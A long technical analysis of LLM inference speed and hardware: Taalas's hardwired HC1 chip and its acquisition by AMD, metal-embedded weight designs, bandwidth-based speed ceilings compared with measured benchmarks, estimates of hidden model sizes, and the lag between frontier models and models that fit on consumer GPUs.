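Taalas, a Toronto startup founded in 2023, presented its HC1 chip in February 2026. According to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*, the chip has 53 billion transistors on 815 square millimetres, about the area of an H100. It runs only Llama 3.1 8B. Under the shortcut of one transistor per weight, it would have room for 53 billion weights, but that model has about 8 billion.

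Taalas claims that a single transistor both stores a 4-bit weight and multiplies by it, according to Futurum Group's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization*. The weights are in mask ROM, a read-only memory whose contents the factory fixes when it makes the chip.

HC1 might work as follows, though this is inferred from the claim and has not been confirmed. With 4-bit weights, any input number has only 16 possible products. A shared circuit could calculate all 16 and put each on its own wire. Each weight's transistor would connect to the wire carrying the right product, so the choice of wire would encode the weight. Each product has several bits, which the wire would have to carry one at a time.

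Even if the claim is exactly right, it accounts for only 8 billion of the 53 billion transistors. The other 45 billion have to add up the products, compute attention, move data and store everything that changes. The Weekly Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, a newsletter article by a Taalas contractor, mentions SRAM for the KV cache and for fine-tuned weights.

At 16 bits per number, storing the cache for one 8,192-token conversation in SRAM would take 52 billion transistors, nearly all the transistors on the chip. HC1 has no HBM to hold what doesn't fit, so it must use shorter contexts, a lower-precision cache or both. The model's weights can't be stored in SRAM, because even at 3 bits each they would need 145 billion transistors.

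HC1 also cannot have a separate adder for every weight, because 8 billion adders would take more than a trillion transistors. At its reported speed, HC1 uses each weight once every 59 microseconds for a given user, which is enough time for one adder to process thousands of weights in sequence. Like an ordinary accelerator, it shares adders among weights, but its weights are already next to the arithmetic circuits.

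### Is 17,000 tokens a second plausible?

Taalas claims almost 17,000 tokens a second for each user. heise online got almost 16,000 from the company's public chatbot. CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* reports 15,000 to 16,000 for typical questions, such as one that produced a book outline of about 1,000 tokens in 0.064 seconds. These readings came from the demo's own counter, and no independent benchmarks existed at launch.

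Hardwareluxx's *74-mal schneller als Nvidia* repeats Taalas's claim that HC1 runs at 74 times NVIDIA's speed, while Wright and colleagues put its lead over GPUs at roughly ten times. The 74 matches a baseline of 230 tokens a second for NVIDIA's H200. With 4.8 TB/s of memory bandwidth, the H200 can read the 16-bit weights at most 298 times a second, so 230 is a believable speed for one user. But HC1 doesn't use 16-bit weights. The next table adds the limits for the 4.9 GB version of the model.

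| System | Basis | Tokens per second, one user | HC1's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | NVIDIA's baseline | 230 | 74× |
| H200 | bandwidth limit, 16-bit weights | 298 | 57× |
| Blackwell | bandwidth limit, 16-bit weights | 497 | 34× |
| Groq | benchmark cited by heise online | 609 | 28× |
| H200 | bandwidth limit, 4.9 GB file | 980 | 17× |
| Blackwell | bandwidth limit, 4.9 GB file | 1,630 | 10× |
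| Cerebras | benchmark cited by heise online | 1,936 | 9× |

A tenfold lead over a current GPU would therefore be right if the GPU ran a compressed model perfectly. The figure may instead come from the comparison with Cerebras, since heise online also writes "almost 10 times" about specialised hardware.

HC1 produces 17,000 tokens a second with 136 trillion multiply-adds a second, about 28% of what an H100 can do at 16 bits, so its speed doesn't come from an unusual amount of arithmetic. Reading the weights from separate memory at that rate, with 4 bits per weight, would take 68 TB/s, more than eight times Blackwell's bandwidth. Even with that bandwidth, a GPU would be too slow, because it takes 4 microseconds to start a matrix multiplication, by Erdil's figure. Starting just one in each of the model's 32 layers would take 128 microseconds, twice as long as HC1 needs for the whole token.

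HC1 trades some quality for speed. It mixes 3-bit and 6-bit weights, and Taalas acknowledges that its answers are worse than those from a GPU running at higher precision. The Weekly Kaitchup's author, who worked on the model's quantization, also sees a clear loss but expects it to be easy to reduce in later chips. Ordinary quantization to 3.6 bits lowered the same model's score on Kurt's benchmarks by about four points, but HC1 uses a different format, so its loss could be smaller or larger.

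### AMD's purchase and the planned successors

AMD (2026) announced on 6 August that it had agreed to buy Taalas. The purchase closed on 17 November, according to the Korean news article *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026). It was worth about $2.9 billion in cash and shares, including up to $1.4 billion that AMD will pay only if certain conditions are met.

AMD plans to add Taalas's technology to its accelerator roadmap and combine it with its Instinct GPUs. AMD named no new hardwired chip in its August announcement. After the deal closed, it still hadn't disclosed which accelerators would use the technology or when, according to *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026), a Russian report.

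Before the purchase, Taalas had planned to release a medium-sized reasoning model on the HC1 platform in spring 2026. Its second-generation platform, HC2, was due in winter and would have a frontier model, denser circuits and standard 4-bit floating-point weights. The company had also simulated DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, on several chips. The Weekly Kaitchup reports a simulated speed of about 12,000 tokens a second per user. At HC1's density, that model would need 84 chips, each with different weights.

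### Putting gpt-oss-120b into the wiring

Liu and colleagues examined what so many different chips would cost. In their design study, they laid out the main circuits with commercial design software and simulated the complete system, but nobody has built it.

One design study began with a separate multiply-add circuit for each of gpt-oss-120b's 116.8 billion weights. At just over 200 transistors each, the circuits would need about 24 trillion transistors. On an assumed 5-nanometre process with 138 million transistors per square millimetre, they would cover 176,000 square millimetres. A factory can print only about 800 square millimetres at a time, so the model would need more than 200 chips.

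Printing a chip requires photomasks, plates that carry the pattern for each layer. Ordinary chips of one type share a set of masks, however many the factory makes. Here every chip contains different weights and needs its own set. At about $30 million per set, the masks alone would cost $6 billion.

To avoid this, Liu and colleagues store the weights in the metal wires above the transistors. They call the method metal embedding. For one output number, it works as follows:

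1. The circuit has 16 regions, one for each possible value of a 4-bit weight.
2. A wire takes each of the 2,880 inputs to the region for its weight. The wire's destination is the only record of the weight.
3. Each region adds up its inputs before multiplying. If the inputs 1, 4, 5 and 2 have the weights 3, 2, 3 and 2, the circuit calculates 3 × (1 + 5) + 2 × (4 + 2) = 30. This takes two multiplications instead of four, and the full circuit needs 16 instead of 2,880.
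4. The inputs arrive one bit at a time, starting with the lowest. For each bit position, a region only has to count how many of its inputs are 1, which takes much less circuitry than adding whole numbers.
5. Sixteen small multipliers apply the weights to the counts, and a small group of adders combines the results.

In a test layout of a 1,024 by 128 matrix, this method took a fifteenth of the area of separate multiply-add circuits. It also took 5% less area than the SRAM needed just to store the same weights. The complete design has 16 chips with a total area of 13,232 square millimetres, including circuits for attention, cache and communication.

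The weights affect only the upper wiring layers, so the 16 chips can share 60 of about 70 masks, including all the most expensive ones. The circuits below those layers are all identical, and the designers can't know in advance how many inputs each region will receive, so they provide counters in slices of 32 inputs. Ninety slices would be enough for 2,880 inputs if every slice were full, and 16 more allow for one partly filled slice in each region.

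| Design | Chip area | Different chips | Cost of masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate circuit per weight | 176,000 mm² | more than 200 | $6 billion |
| Weights in the wiring, separate masks | 13,232 mm² | 16 | $480 million |
| Weights in the wiring, shared masks | 13,232 mm² | 16 | $65 million |
| Later update of the weights | 13,232 mm² | 16 | $37 million |

Liu and colleagues estimate the total one-time cost at $184 million. Of that, $119 million is for wafers, packaging, testing, design tools and other services, so the $6 billion should be compared with the remaining $65 million.

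At the assumed density, the hardwired arrays take up the area of about 11 transistors per weight, and the whole chips about 16. This design and HC1 come much closer to the shortcut than Sze's 400, but they do so by sharing arithmetic circuits among many weights.

### Speed and energy with many users

Hardwired chips save the most energy when they serve one user. An HC1 card draws about 250 watts, so it uses 15 millijoules per token at the claimed speed. An H200 that draws its full 700 watts to produce 230 tokens a second uses 3 joules per token, about 200 times as much.

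Batching reduces this advantage. In the ideal case calculated earlier, an H100 serves 295 users of Llama 3 8B at 209 tokens a second each. At 700 watts, that is 11 millijoules per token, slightly less than HC1's figure. Real GPUs use considerably more energy per token than this, and HC1's total output may rise with more users.

Cost follows the same pattern. The Weekly Kaitchup compares HC1's cost of 0.75 cents per million tokens with the 10 cents Cerebras charges, but the Cerebras figure is a price, not a cost. A fully shared H100 would ideally cost just under a cent per million tokens.

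The comparison in Liu and colleagues' paper is less convincing. They predict 249,960 tokens a second for their design, 5,555 times the 45 they measured on an H100. Their figure is a total for 216 simultaneous conversations, so each user would get about 1,160 tokens a second. The H100 should also be much faster than 45 tokens a second. When it runs gpt-oss-120b for one user, it reads roughly 6 GB of weights per token, so its memory bandwidth limits it to about 570 tokens a second. The measured speed is less than a tenth of that, and batching would raise the H100's total further.

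If one copy of the system that Liu and colleagues propose ran at full speed for three years, its total cost of $186 million would come to about $7.90 per million tokens. An H100 rented at $2 an hour and running at 570 tokens a second would cost about $1 per million. The owner would need about eight fully used copies to match the H100. Additional copies are cheap once the masks exist, so the design could make sense for a model with very heavy use, but probably not as a single system.

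Attention also limits the savings. Wright and colleagues point out that a hardwired chip doesn't need to fetch weights but still has to read and write the KV cache. Liu and colleagues give each chip 320 MB of fast memory for the cache, or 5.1 GB across all the chips. At 16 bits per value, the cache for 216 users with 2,048 tokens each takes about 17 GB, so most of it would have to go into HBM, which the design also includes.

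### A fixed model in a changing field

The owner of such a chip can't replace its model with a better one. HC1's model, Llama 3.1 8B, dates from mid-2024 and was already old when the chip appeared. If a better model makes the chip obsolete, the chip loses most of its value, whereas a GPU can load the new weights.

Taalas's HC1 supports low-rank adapters, small additional matrices in rewritable memory that adjust the output of the fixed ones. These can adapt the model to a style or a specialised task, but are unlikely to make it match a next-generation model. Taalas also says it can turn a new model into working cards in about two months. Liu and colleagues estimate that changing the weights in hardware built for gpt-oss-120b would cost $44.3 million, including manufacturing, provided that the model's structure stays the same.

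Jon Peddie Research's *AMD buys Taalas and a very different idea about AI inference* argues that the risk of hardwiring a model is smaller inside AMD. On its own, Taalas had to choose the right model, find enough buyers and hope the model still mattered when the chips arrived. AMD can use GPUs for work that needs flexibility and hardwire only models with steady demand.

Mixture-of-experts models are less suited to hardwired chips, because the chip needs circuitry even for the experts that a token doesn't use. In gpt-oss-120b, that is 124 of the 128 experts in each layer. A GPU system can keep idle experts in relatively cheap DRAM, but on a hardwired chip they take up processor-grade silicon. Liu and colleagues estimate a one-time cost of $353 million for DeepSeek-V3 and $69 million for the dense model QwQ-32B, even though the two use similar numbers of weights per token (37 billion and 32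 billion). For Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights, they estimate $462 million.

Idle experts use little power. In Liu and colleagues' design, the hardwired arrays occupy 69% of each chip's area but use only 25% of its power. The problem is therefore mostly the cost of making the chips, which is lower for dense models. Liu and colleagues estimate $38 million for Llama 3 8B. Taalas spent about $30 million on its first product, according to heise online, though it used an older manufacturing process.

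### Models without transistors for their weights

Wright and colleagues propose going further and letting a physical material do the calculation. In their "physical foundation model", the material's structure contains the weights, and signals traveling through it produce the output. They suggest making a new version about once a year, as developers now do with large models.

One example is a block of glass that stores the weights as tiny variations in how strongly it bends light. A modulator turns the input into light pulses, the glass changes them as they pass through, and detectors read the result. At high intensity, the glass responds nonlinearly to the light, as the layers of a neural network require. Each weight takes up roughly one cubic wavelength. With a wavelength of one micrometre, a trillion weights would fit in a cubic centimetre and 10^15 in a cube with sides of 10 centimetres.

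Wright and colleagues are interested in such sizes because conventional memory would be impractical for the largest models they imagine. A model with 10^18 weights would take up an exabyte at 8 bits per weight, and reading it once at a terabit per second would take about 90 days. They consider even that size plausible for a physical model by some measures.

This is a proposal based on rough calculations, and nobody has demonstrated a language model of this kind. The manufactured material would differ somewhat from the trained model, so it might need programmable electronics to correct its errors. Developers would also need a way to train models far larger than today's. According to Wright and colleagues, the largest existing analog chip with programmable weights has fewer than 100 million of them, about one-eightieth as many as Llama 3.1 8B.

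## Measured speeds compared with calculated ones

The GPU speeds calculated so far are best cases, found by dividing memory bandwidth by the bytes read per token. When one person uses a dense model on one machine, decent software usually reaches 60% to 90% of that maximum. The estimate is less reliable for small mixture-of-experts models on fast cards, and long prompts can take many times longer than expected.

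### One user on one machine

*LLM inference speed of light* (2024), a programmer's blog post, compares calculated and measured times on an RTX 4090, a gaming card that reads 1,008 GB/s from its memory. Mistral 7B multiplies by 7.1 billion weights for each token. At 16 bits each, the weights take up 14.2 GB, so reading them takes at least 14.1 milliseconds per token. The blogger's own program took 15.4 milliseconds, around 90% of the best possible speed.

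llama.cpp took 17.1 milliseconds at 16 bits, 10.3 at 8.5 bits and 6.7 at 4.5 bits. The post gives these as 82%, 71% and 58% of the ceiling and suggests that the code for the smaller formats has room for improvement. In all three cases, though, llama.cpp took about 3 milliseconds longer than reading the weights requires. The percentage falls mainly because the reading gets shorter while the extra time stays the same.

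NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a desktop machine, has 128 GB of memory, far more than a gaming card, but reads it at only 273 GB/s. Ollama ran each model on it ten times for *NVIDIA DGX Spark performance* (2025), using version 0.12.6 of its program. The prompt asked for a summary of the first 200 lines of a novel, and answers stopped at 500 tokens. The next table compares six of the results with the ceiling. Its last column shows the extra time per token divided by the number of weights the model uses.

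| Model | Format | Read per token | Ceiling, tokens/s | Measured, tokens/s | Share of ceiling | Extra time per billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4-bit | 4.9 GB | 55.7 | 38.0 | 68% | 1.0 ms |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8-bit | 8.5 GB | 32.1 | 25.2 | 79% | 1.1 ms |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4-bit | 17 GB | 16.1 | 10.8 | 67% | 1.1 ms |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4-bit | 43 GB | 6.3 | 4.42 | 70% | 1.0 ms |
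| gpt-oss-20b | 4-bit and 16-bit | 3.7 GB | 74 | 58.3 | 79% | 1.0 ms |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4-bit and 16-bit | 4.9 GB | 56 | 41.1 | 74% | 1.2 ms |

For the dense models, the calculations use the file size as the amount read. This includes the whole table that converts tokens to vectors, although the hardware needs only one row of it, and leaves out the KV cache. For the 4-bit Llama 3.1 8B, each error is roughly 0.3 GB, so they nearly cancel.

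The last column varies much less than the share of the ceiling. On this machine, adding one millisecond per billion active weights to the reading time predicts all six speeds to within about 5%. The extra time probably comes from unpacking and multiplying each weight, if some of that work doesn't overlap with the reading. However, the correction is based on the same six speeds it predicts, and it applies only to one machine and one version of Ollama. For llama.cpp on the RTX 4090, the extra time is only about 0.4 milliseconds per billion weights.

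Even the uncorrected ceiling can show that a slow model is running normally. In *Trouble with Llama 70b 3.3 Instruct FP8 Model*, a forum post, a Spark owner asks for help because the 8-bit model produces only 2 to 3 tokens a second. The Spark can read the model's 70 GB of weights at most 3.9 times a second, so that speed is about normal. LMSYS's *NVIDIA DGX Spark In-Depth Review* (2025) reports 2.7 tokens a second for Llama 3.1 70B at the same precision.

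### Why gpt-oss-20b falls so far short on a fast card

LMSYS also ran gpt-oss-20b on an RTX 5090, a gaming card that reads its memory at about 1,800 GB/s, and got 205 tokens a second in Ollama with one user. If each of the 3.6 billion active weights took 4.25 bits, the card would read 1.9 GB per token and could generate at most about 940 tokens a second, more than four times the measured speed.

But only the expert weights use the 4-bit format. Ollama notes that its version keeps the attention layers at 16 bits, as OpenAI intended, while some files with the same label compress them to 8 bits. About 2.4 billion of the active weights belong to experts and take 1.3 GB. At 16 bits, the other 1.2 billion take 2.4 GB. Reading all 3.7 GB for each token lowers the calculated maximum to about 490 tokens a second, and the measured speed is 42% of that.

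This still leaves 2.8 milliseconds per token that reading the weights doesn't explain. Erdil allows 4 microseconds for starting a matrix multiplication. At that rate, the gap would correspond to 700 separate operations, or about 29 in each of the model's 24 layers. A mixture-of-experts layer has many small steps, such as scoring the experts and combining their outputs, so the time spent starting operations could account for much of the gap. Confirming that would require a profile of the running program, which LMSYS's review doesn't include.

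The same test on the Spark gave 49.7 tokens a second, 67% of its ceiling. Fixed overhead matters less there because reading from memory takes so much longer. LMSYS concludes that bandwidth is the Spark's main limit. That is right, but the RTX 5090 has 6.6 times the bandwidth and was only 4.1 times as fast, so a buyer who compared them by bandwidth alone would overestimate the RTX 5090's advantage.

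Software also changes the result on identical hardware. Raschka's *DGX Spark and Mac Mini for Local PyTorch Development* reports roughly 45 tokens a second for gpt-oss-20b in Ollama on a Spark. LMSYS got 49.7, and Ollama's test, published ten days after LMSYS's, gave 58.3. LMSYS's *Optimizing GPT-OSS on NVIDIA DGX Spark*, from early November 2025, reports around 70 in SGLang. If SGLang kept the same parts at 16 bits, this speed is about 95% of the ceiling.

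Raschka also got roughly 45 on a Mac Mini with Apple's M4 Pro chip. The two machines have very different processors but the same listed bandwidth, 273 GB/s, so the result supports using bandwidth to compare machines when their software is equally good.

### Several users on one machine

With one user, LMSYS measured 20.5 tokens a second for an 8-bit Llama 3.1 8B in SGLang on the Spark. With 32 users, the total rose to 368 tokens a second, but each user's speed fell to 11.5. LMSYS calls this linear scaling, which would have given a total of 656. Reading 32 separate KV caches could explain the whole slowdown if each user had about 2,500 tokens of text.

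In *Theoretical Upper Bounds for LLM Throughput*, Solmaz (2026) checks a similar calculation for a mixture-of-experts model. The estimate for a Gemma 4 model serving 16 users on the Spark is 333 tokens a second in total. Someone reported 16 to 18 tokens a second per user, or 256 to 288 in total, which is 77% to 86% of the estimate. Solmaz had not verified the report and describes the post, written with AI help, as a work in progress.

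The machine could also run faster than calculated. The estimate assumes independent routing, but users who ask about similar things may share experts.

### A model that fits but takes half an hour to start

In September 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* tested a dense open-weight model that Alibaba had released about two weeks earlier. At 4 bits its weights take up around 17 GB, so they fit on any of the three gaming cards in the test. The model accepts up to 262,000 tokens of text and has built-in multi-token prediction, the drafting method that DeepSeek-V3 also uses.

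The cards ran under Linux in a desktop PC with 64 GB of system memory. Tom's Hardware tried llama.cpp first, then SGLang and vLLM, another serving program designed mainly for data centres.

| Cards | Software | Context available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One RTX 5090 (32 GB) | llama.cpp | 262,000 tokens | about 30 minutes to the first token at long contexts |
| One RTX 5090 | vLLM | 32,000 tokens | 20 tokens/s |
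| One RTX 5090 | SGLang | 37,740 tokens | almost three times vLLM's speed |
| Two RTX 5090s | vLLM | 262,000 tokens | 70–80 tokens/s |
| Two RTX 5090s | vLLM with multi-token prediction | 262,000 tokens | 100–110 tokens/s |
| One RTX 4090 (24 GB) | llama.cpp | about 112,000 tokens | same slowdown at long contexts |
| One RTX 3090 (24 GB) | llama.cpp | about 112,000 tokens | no such slowdown |

Memory bandwidth limits an RTX 5090 to about 106 tokens a second with 17 GB of weights. vLLM reached less than a fifth of that speed on one card, and SGLang reached somewhat more than half. The two programs may have used files of slightly different sizes, but that difference is far too small to explain a roughly threefold gap in speed.

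Adding a second card raised vLLM's speed from 20 to between 70 and 80. Two cards have twice the bandwidth of one, so if bandwidth were the only limit, the speed would have doubled at most. Something else must have been slowing the single card, possibly the shortage of memory.

Memory was tight. To load the model, vLLM needed 64 GB of swap space on disk in addition to the 64 GB of system memory. On a single RTX 5090, vLLM didn't have enough memory for multi-token prediction. The 24 GB cards held 112,000 tokens only with an 8-bit KV cache, and this left so little memory that Tom's Hardware recommends a separate graphics card for the screen.

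If the half-hour case involved close to 262,000 tokens, Qwen had to do about 14 quadrillion operations with its weights (2 × 27 billion × 262,000). LMSYS's RTX 5090 processed gpt-oss-20b's prompts at 8,519 tokens a second, or about 61 trillion operations a second. At that rate, Qwen's full prompt would take roughly four minutes.

That leaves out the comparisons between tokens in attention, which grow with the square of the prompt's length. Solmaz gives the total for ordinary attention as approximately

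attention operations = 2 × layers × vector length × (prompt tokens)²

Here the vector length is the combined length of a layer's query heads. It is 4,096 for Llama 3 8B, so a 1,000-token prompt takes 0.26 trillion operations for attention and 16 trillion for the weights. A 131,072-token prompt takes 4,500 trillion for attention and 2,100 trillion for the weights, so counting only the weights would underestimate the work by a factor of three.

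Extra arithmetic is still an unlikely explanation for the half hour. The RTX 3090 is two generations older than the RTX 5090 and has slower arithmetic circuits, yet it didn't slow down in the same way. A lack of memory doesn't explain the pattern well either, since the RTX 3090 and 4090 both have 24 GB, but only the 4090 had the problem. Tom's Hardware suspects a bug in llama.cpp, and the comparison between the cards supports this explanation.

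With long contexts, a DGX Spark often finished its answer well before the RTX 5090 with llama.cpp, despite having less than a sixth of the bandwidth. A Spark cost about $5,000 at the time, while the PC with two RTX 5090s would have cost over $13,000. The tests used each program as it was a few weeks after the model's release, so an update could reverse the result. They are better evidence of what a buyer could run that month than of the cards' limits.

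### What a detailed simulation can predict

The simulator in *LLMCompass* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2024) came much closer to measured times. It divides each matrix into tiles that fit in the chip's small internal memories, then searches for the fastest way to schedule the work. It also includes the time the hardware needs to start an operation, which the team measured by running each operation on an input of size 1.

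The team compared the simulator's predictions with speeds measured on four NVIDIA A100s and on eight Google TPU cores. The average error was 0.69% for prefill and 7.5% for decode, or 4.1% overall. Prefill was easier to predict, probably because its large operations keep the chip busy and hide much of the overhead.

These results come from single layers of GPT-3, with a batch of eight and 2,048 tokens of input, so they provide little evidence about a public service, where prompts vary in length and users arrive at unpredictable times. The average error for individual operations was 10.9%, more than twice the error for the layers.

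Zhang and colleagues also found that, in one matrix multiplication, the A100 reached 50% of its theoretical speed and an AMD MI210 less than 25%. They suspect that the manufacturers' software chooses a poor schedule for some matrix sizes. Comparing chips by their data sheets can therefore favour the one with weaker software.

### Commercial services

Erdil compared his formula with 2024 data from Artificial Analysis, a company that measures the speed and price of AI services. Fireworks was the fastest provider for both models he looked at, excluding Groq, which uses its own chips. It served Llama 3 8B at about 400 tokens a second for 20 cents per million tokens, and Llama 3 70B at about 150 tokens a second for 90 cents per million.

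Erdil concludes that both speeds were within a factor of two of the maximum, and that the prices were less than twice the cost of renting the GPUs. But his simplest formula gives maximum speeds of 966 tokens a second for the 8B model, 2.4 times the measured speed, and 234 for the 70B. His factor of two presumably refers to the best speed for a service with a limited number of users, which he also calculated.

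Erdil's rule that speed is inversely proportional to the square root of a dense model's size matches measured speeds surprisingly well. Starting from 400 tokens a second for the 8B model, it predicts 135 for the 70B model and 56 for the 405B model, and Erdil found both consistent with what leading providers achieved. The rule also fits older measurements of Google's PaLM models. The versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters took at best 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token. Starting from 4 milliseconds for the smallest, the rule predicts 11 and 33 for the other two.

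The formula's agreement with providers' measured speeds is weaker evidence than a test on a known machine. Outsiders usually can't see how many GPUs a provider uses, what precision it runs the model at, or whether it uses a draft model to speed up generation. A provider that halved the precision and used slow software could match the formula by accident. The comparison also covers only dense models, and services may run below their top speed to save money.

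In the lecture that Solmaz summarises, Pope calculates a batch size of 2,400 requests for DeepSeek's large mixture-of-experts model. He says companies actually run batches two or three times as large because real hardware is less efficient than the formula assumes.

*What Actually Determines LLM Inference Speed in 2026?* (Narahari, 2026), an article on a cloud company's blog, cites Artificial Analysis measurements from August 2026 in which the same 31-billion-parameter model ran at 870 tokens a second on one system and 3,431 on another. If the faster system stored each weight in 5 bits and read all the weights once for each token, it would need 66 TB/s of bandwidth, about as much as eight Blackwell Ultra GPUs have together. The provider may instead have used speculative decoding or chips that store the weights in SRAM.

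### Guessing the size of a hidden model

People try to estimate the undisclosed parameter counts of closed models from price or speed. Llama 3 70B can serve as a test because its size is known. Fireworks charged 90 cents per million tokens, which pays for 1,620 seconds on an H100 at $2 an hour. If Fireworks sold at cost and needed all that time to produce the tokens, each GPU produced 617 tokens a second. At that rate, an H100 running at full arithmetic speed could use 800 billion weights per token, more than eleven times the real number.

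Comparing Llama 3 70B with a smaller model from the same provider works better. It cost 4.5 times as much as Llama 3 8B, which would imply 36 billion weights if price were proportional to size. The 8B model was 2.7 times as fast, which implies about 57 billion under the square-root rule. The speed-based estimate is good, but it helps that both models are dense, belong to the same family and were served by the same company.

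Without those similarities, the method's estimates can be very wrong. The square-root rule would suggest that the two speeds in Narahari's article come from two models, one 16 times the size of the other, when both come from the same model. Fast modes cause similar errors. A service that runs 2.5 times as fast for six times the price would seem to have a model about a sixth of the size if judged by speed, or six times the size if judged by price.

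Even when the hardware is known, a wide range of parameter counts is possible. Suppose a service produces 100 tokens a second for each user on eight H100s, which together can read 26.8 TB/s. The chips could read at most 268 GB in the 10 milliseconds each token takes. The next table gives the number of weights under two sets of plausible assumptions, ignoring the time the chips spend exchanging data.

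| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of bandwidth reached | 50% | 90% |
| Tokens per pass, with multi-token prediction in the high case | 1 | 1.8 |
| Data read per pass | 134 GB | 434 GB |
| Share used for KV caches | 50% | 10% |
| Weights read per pass | 67 GB | 391 GB |
| Bits per weight | 16 | 4.5 |
| Number of weights read | 34 billion | about 700 billion |

The two estimates differ by a factor of about 20. The caches take a larger share when the batch is larger or the conversations are longer, and an outsider can't see the batch size or other users' conversations.

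Knowing exactly how many weights a mixture-of-experts model reads wouldn't be enough to determine its size. With a large batch, a model with 700 billion total weights might use only about 20 billion for each token, if its active share were similar to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. The total could also be larger than the number read if the batch is small.

The low estimate isn't a true minimum either, because a provider can run a small model slowly to serve more people. Speed is more useful for setting an upper limit on the model's size. On known hardware, a model can't read more data per pass than the memory can deliver in that time, whatever the provider's reasons for choosing that speed.

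Price differences within one service can reveal something about a model's structure, but only with further assumptions. According to Solmaz, Google charges 50% more per token for Gemini 3.1 once the context exceeds 200,000 tokens. Pope supposes that this is roughly the length at which reading the KV cache begins to take longer than the arithmetic. Using his ratio of 300 between arithmetic speed and bandwidth, he gets

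cache bytes per token = active parameters ÷ (300 × 200,000)

If the model has 100 billion active parameters, its cache takes about 1.7 KB per token. Pope considers this plausible for a design that shares one cache among many layers, though perhaps a little small. But he assumed the 100 billion. With 50 billion the cache would take 0.8 KB per token, and with 400 billion it would take 6.7 KB, so at best the price boundary gives the ratio of cache size to active parameters. Google may also have chosen 200,000 simply because it is a round number.

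## How long frontier performance has taken to reach consumer hardware

No gaming card can hold a frontier model, but small models keep improving, and those that fit on a card eventually match the frontier's earlier scores. In a 2025 study, Epoch AI measured the delay. The best models for a single gaming card were about six to seven months behind the best models of any kind on three of the study's four measures, and about a year behind on the fourth.

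### Epoch AI's comparison

Epoch AI included open-weight models with up to 28 billion parameters while NVIDIA's RTX 4090 was the top gaming card, and up to 40 billion once the RTX 5090 had replaced it. It found candidates in two public rankings. It took the models' scores from Artificial Analysis where possible and otherwise from its own tests. It used developers' figures only when it had neither, because they tend to be slightly higher.

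| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | broad knowledge and reasoning | 7.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | a composite of several benchmarks | 6.3 months |
| LM Arena | which of two answers users prefer | 12.4 months |

For each measure, Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the scores of each group's top-scoring models by release date and used the average distance between the two lines as the lag. It also refitted the lines to 500 random resamples of the data to see how uncertain the slopes were. Logistic curves, which suit scores that can't exceed 100%, gave very similar results.

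For example, OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, 84% on MMLU-Pro and 52 on the Artificial Analysis index. Seven months later, in July 2025, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B, which fits on an RTX 5090, scored 74%, 82% and 51.

The agreement between the first three lags is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Artificial Analysis index at the time included both GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. LM Arena is the most independent of the four measures and shows the longest lag. But small models were catching up there, gaining 125 points a year compared with 80 for the frontier, so a single average probably understates the lag early in the period and overstates it at the end.

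### Testing the memory budget

The limits of 28 and 40 billion parameters come from a memory budget of 0.54 bytes per weight, 6.6 GiB for the KV cache of an 8,192-token context at 8 bits, and 2 GiB of overhead. Two of these figures make the limits too low, and the third makes them too high.

The largest error is in the cache. Epoch AI's figure of 6.6 GiB for 8,192 tokens is about 865,000 bytes per token. Llama 3 70B, whose query heads share keys and values, needs only 163,840 bytes per token at 8 bits, although it is much larger than any model in the study. Epoch AI describes its assumption as "Llama-class", but the figure looks like one for an older design without sharing. Llama 2 13B, whose query heads don't share keys and values, needs 409,600 bytes per token at the same precision, and a model twice its size would need more.

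Tom's Hardware fitted Qwen3.8 27B and 112,000 tokens of 8-bit cache on a 24 GB card. At Epoch AI's rate, the cache alone would have taken 97 GB, so this result also supports a smaller figure.

Epoch AI also converts the cards' advertised memory from GB to GiB, which reduces 24 GB to 22.4 GiB and 32 GB to 29.8 GiB. This conversion seems unnecessary for graphics cards. The "16 GB" card that Qiu and colleagues used reported 17.1 billion bytes, or 15.9 GiB, so its advertised size was already in GiB. If the same is true of the two larger cards, they have about 24 and 32 GiB.

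The weights take more room than the budget allows. Common 4-bit files average about 4.9 bits, or 0.61 bytes, per weight. Engadget lists Gemma 3 27B at 17 GB, but the budget would allow only 14.6 GB.

The next table makes these corrections one after another. It uses Llama 3 70B's cache for every model, which is generous for smaller ones.

| Assumptions | Largest model, RTX 4090 | Largest model, RTX 5090 |
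|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's budget, 8,192 tokens | 27 billion | 42 billion |
| with 24 and 32 GiB of memory | 31 billion | 47 billion |
| and a cache with shared keys and values | 41 billion | 57 billion |
| and 0.61 bytes per weight | 37 billion | 51 billion |
| and 20,000 tokens | 33 billion | 47 billion |
| Epoch AI's original budget, 20,000 tokens | 11 billion | 25 billion |

Epoch AI considers the 20,000-token case because reasoning models can write answers that long. It estimates the cache at 15 GiB and warns that its limits on model size are therefore somewhat high for long contexts. With shared keys and values, the cache takes only about 3 GiB, so the RTX 4090 can hold a larger model at 20,000 tokens than Epoch AI allowed at 8,192.

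The corrections change the parameter limits more than they change the lag. No model in Epoch AI's list has more than 33 billion parameters, so raising the limit for the RTX 5090 would add no models from that list. Raising it for the RTX 4090 could shorten the lag. Claude 3 Opus scored 47% on GPQA Diamond in February 2024, and Qwen2.5 32B matched it in September, less than seven months later. Under the RTX 4090's 28-billion-parameter limit, the first listed model to reach that score was Microsoft's Phi 4 in December, more than nine months after Claude 3 Opus.

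### Models that fit one card in 2026

Artificial Analysis revised its index several times in 2026, and scores from different versions aren't comparable. Qwen3.5 35B A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, scored 37 in April, but Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4 12B vs Qwen3.5 35B A3B* lists it at 30 on version 4.1.1 because the tests had changed.

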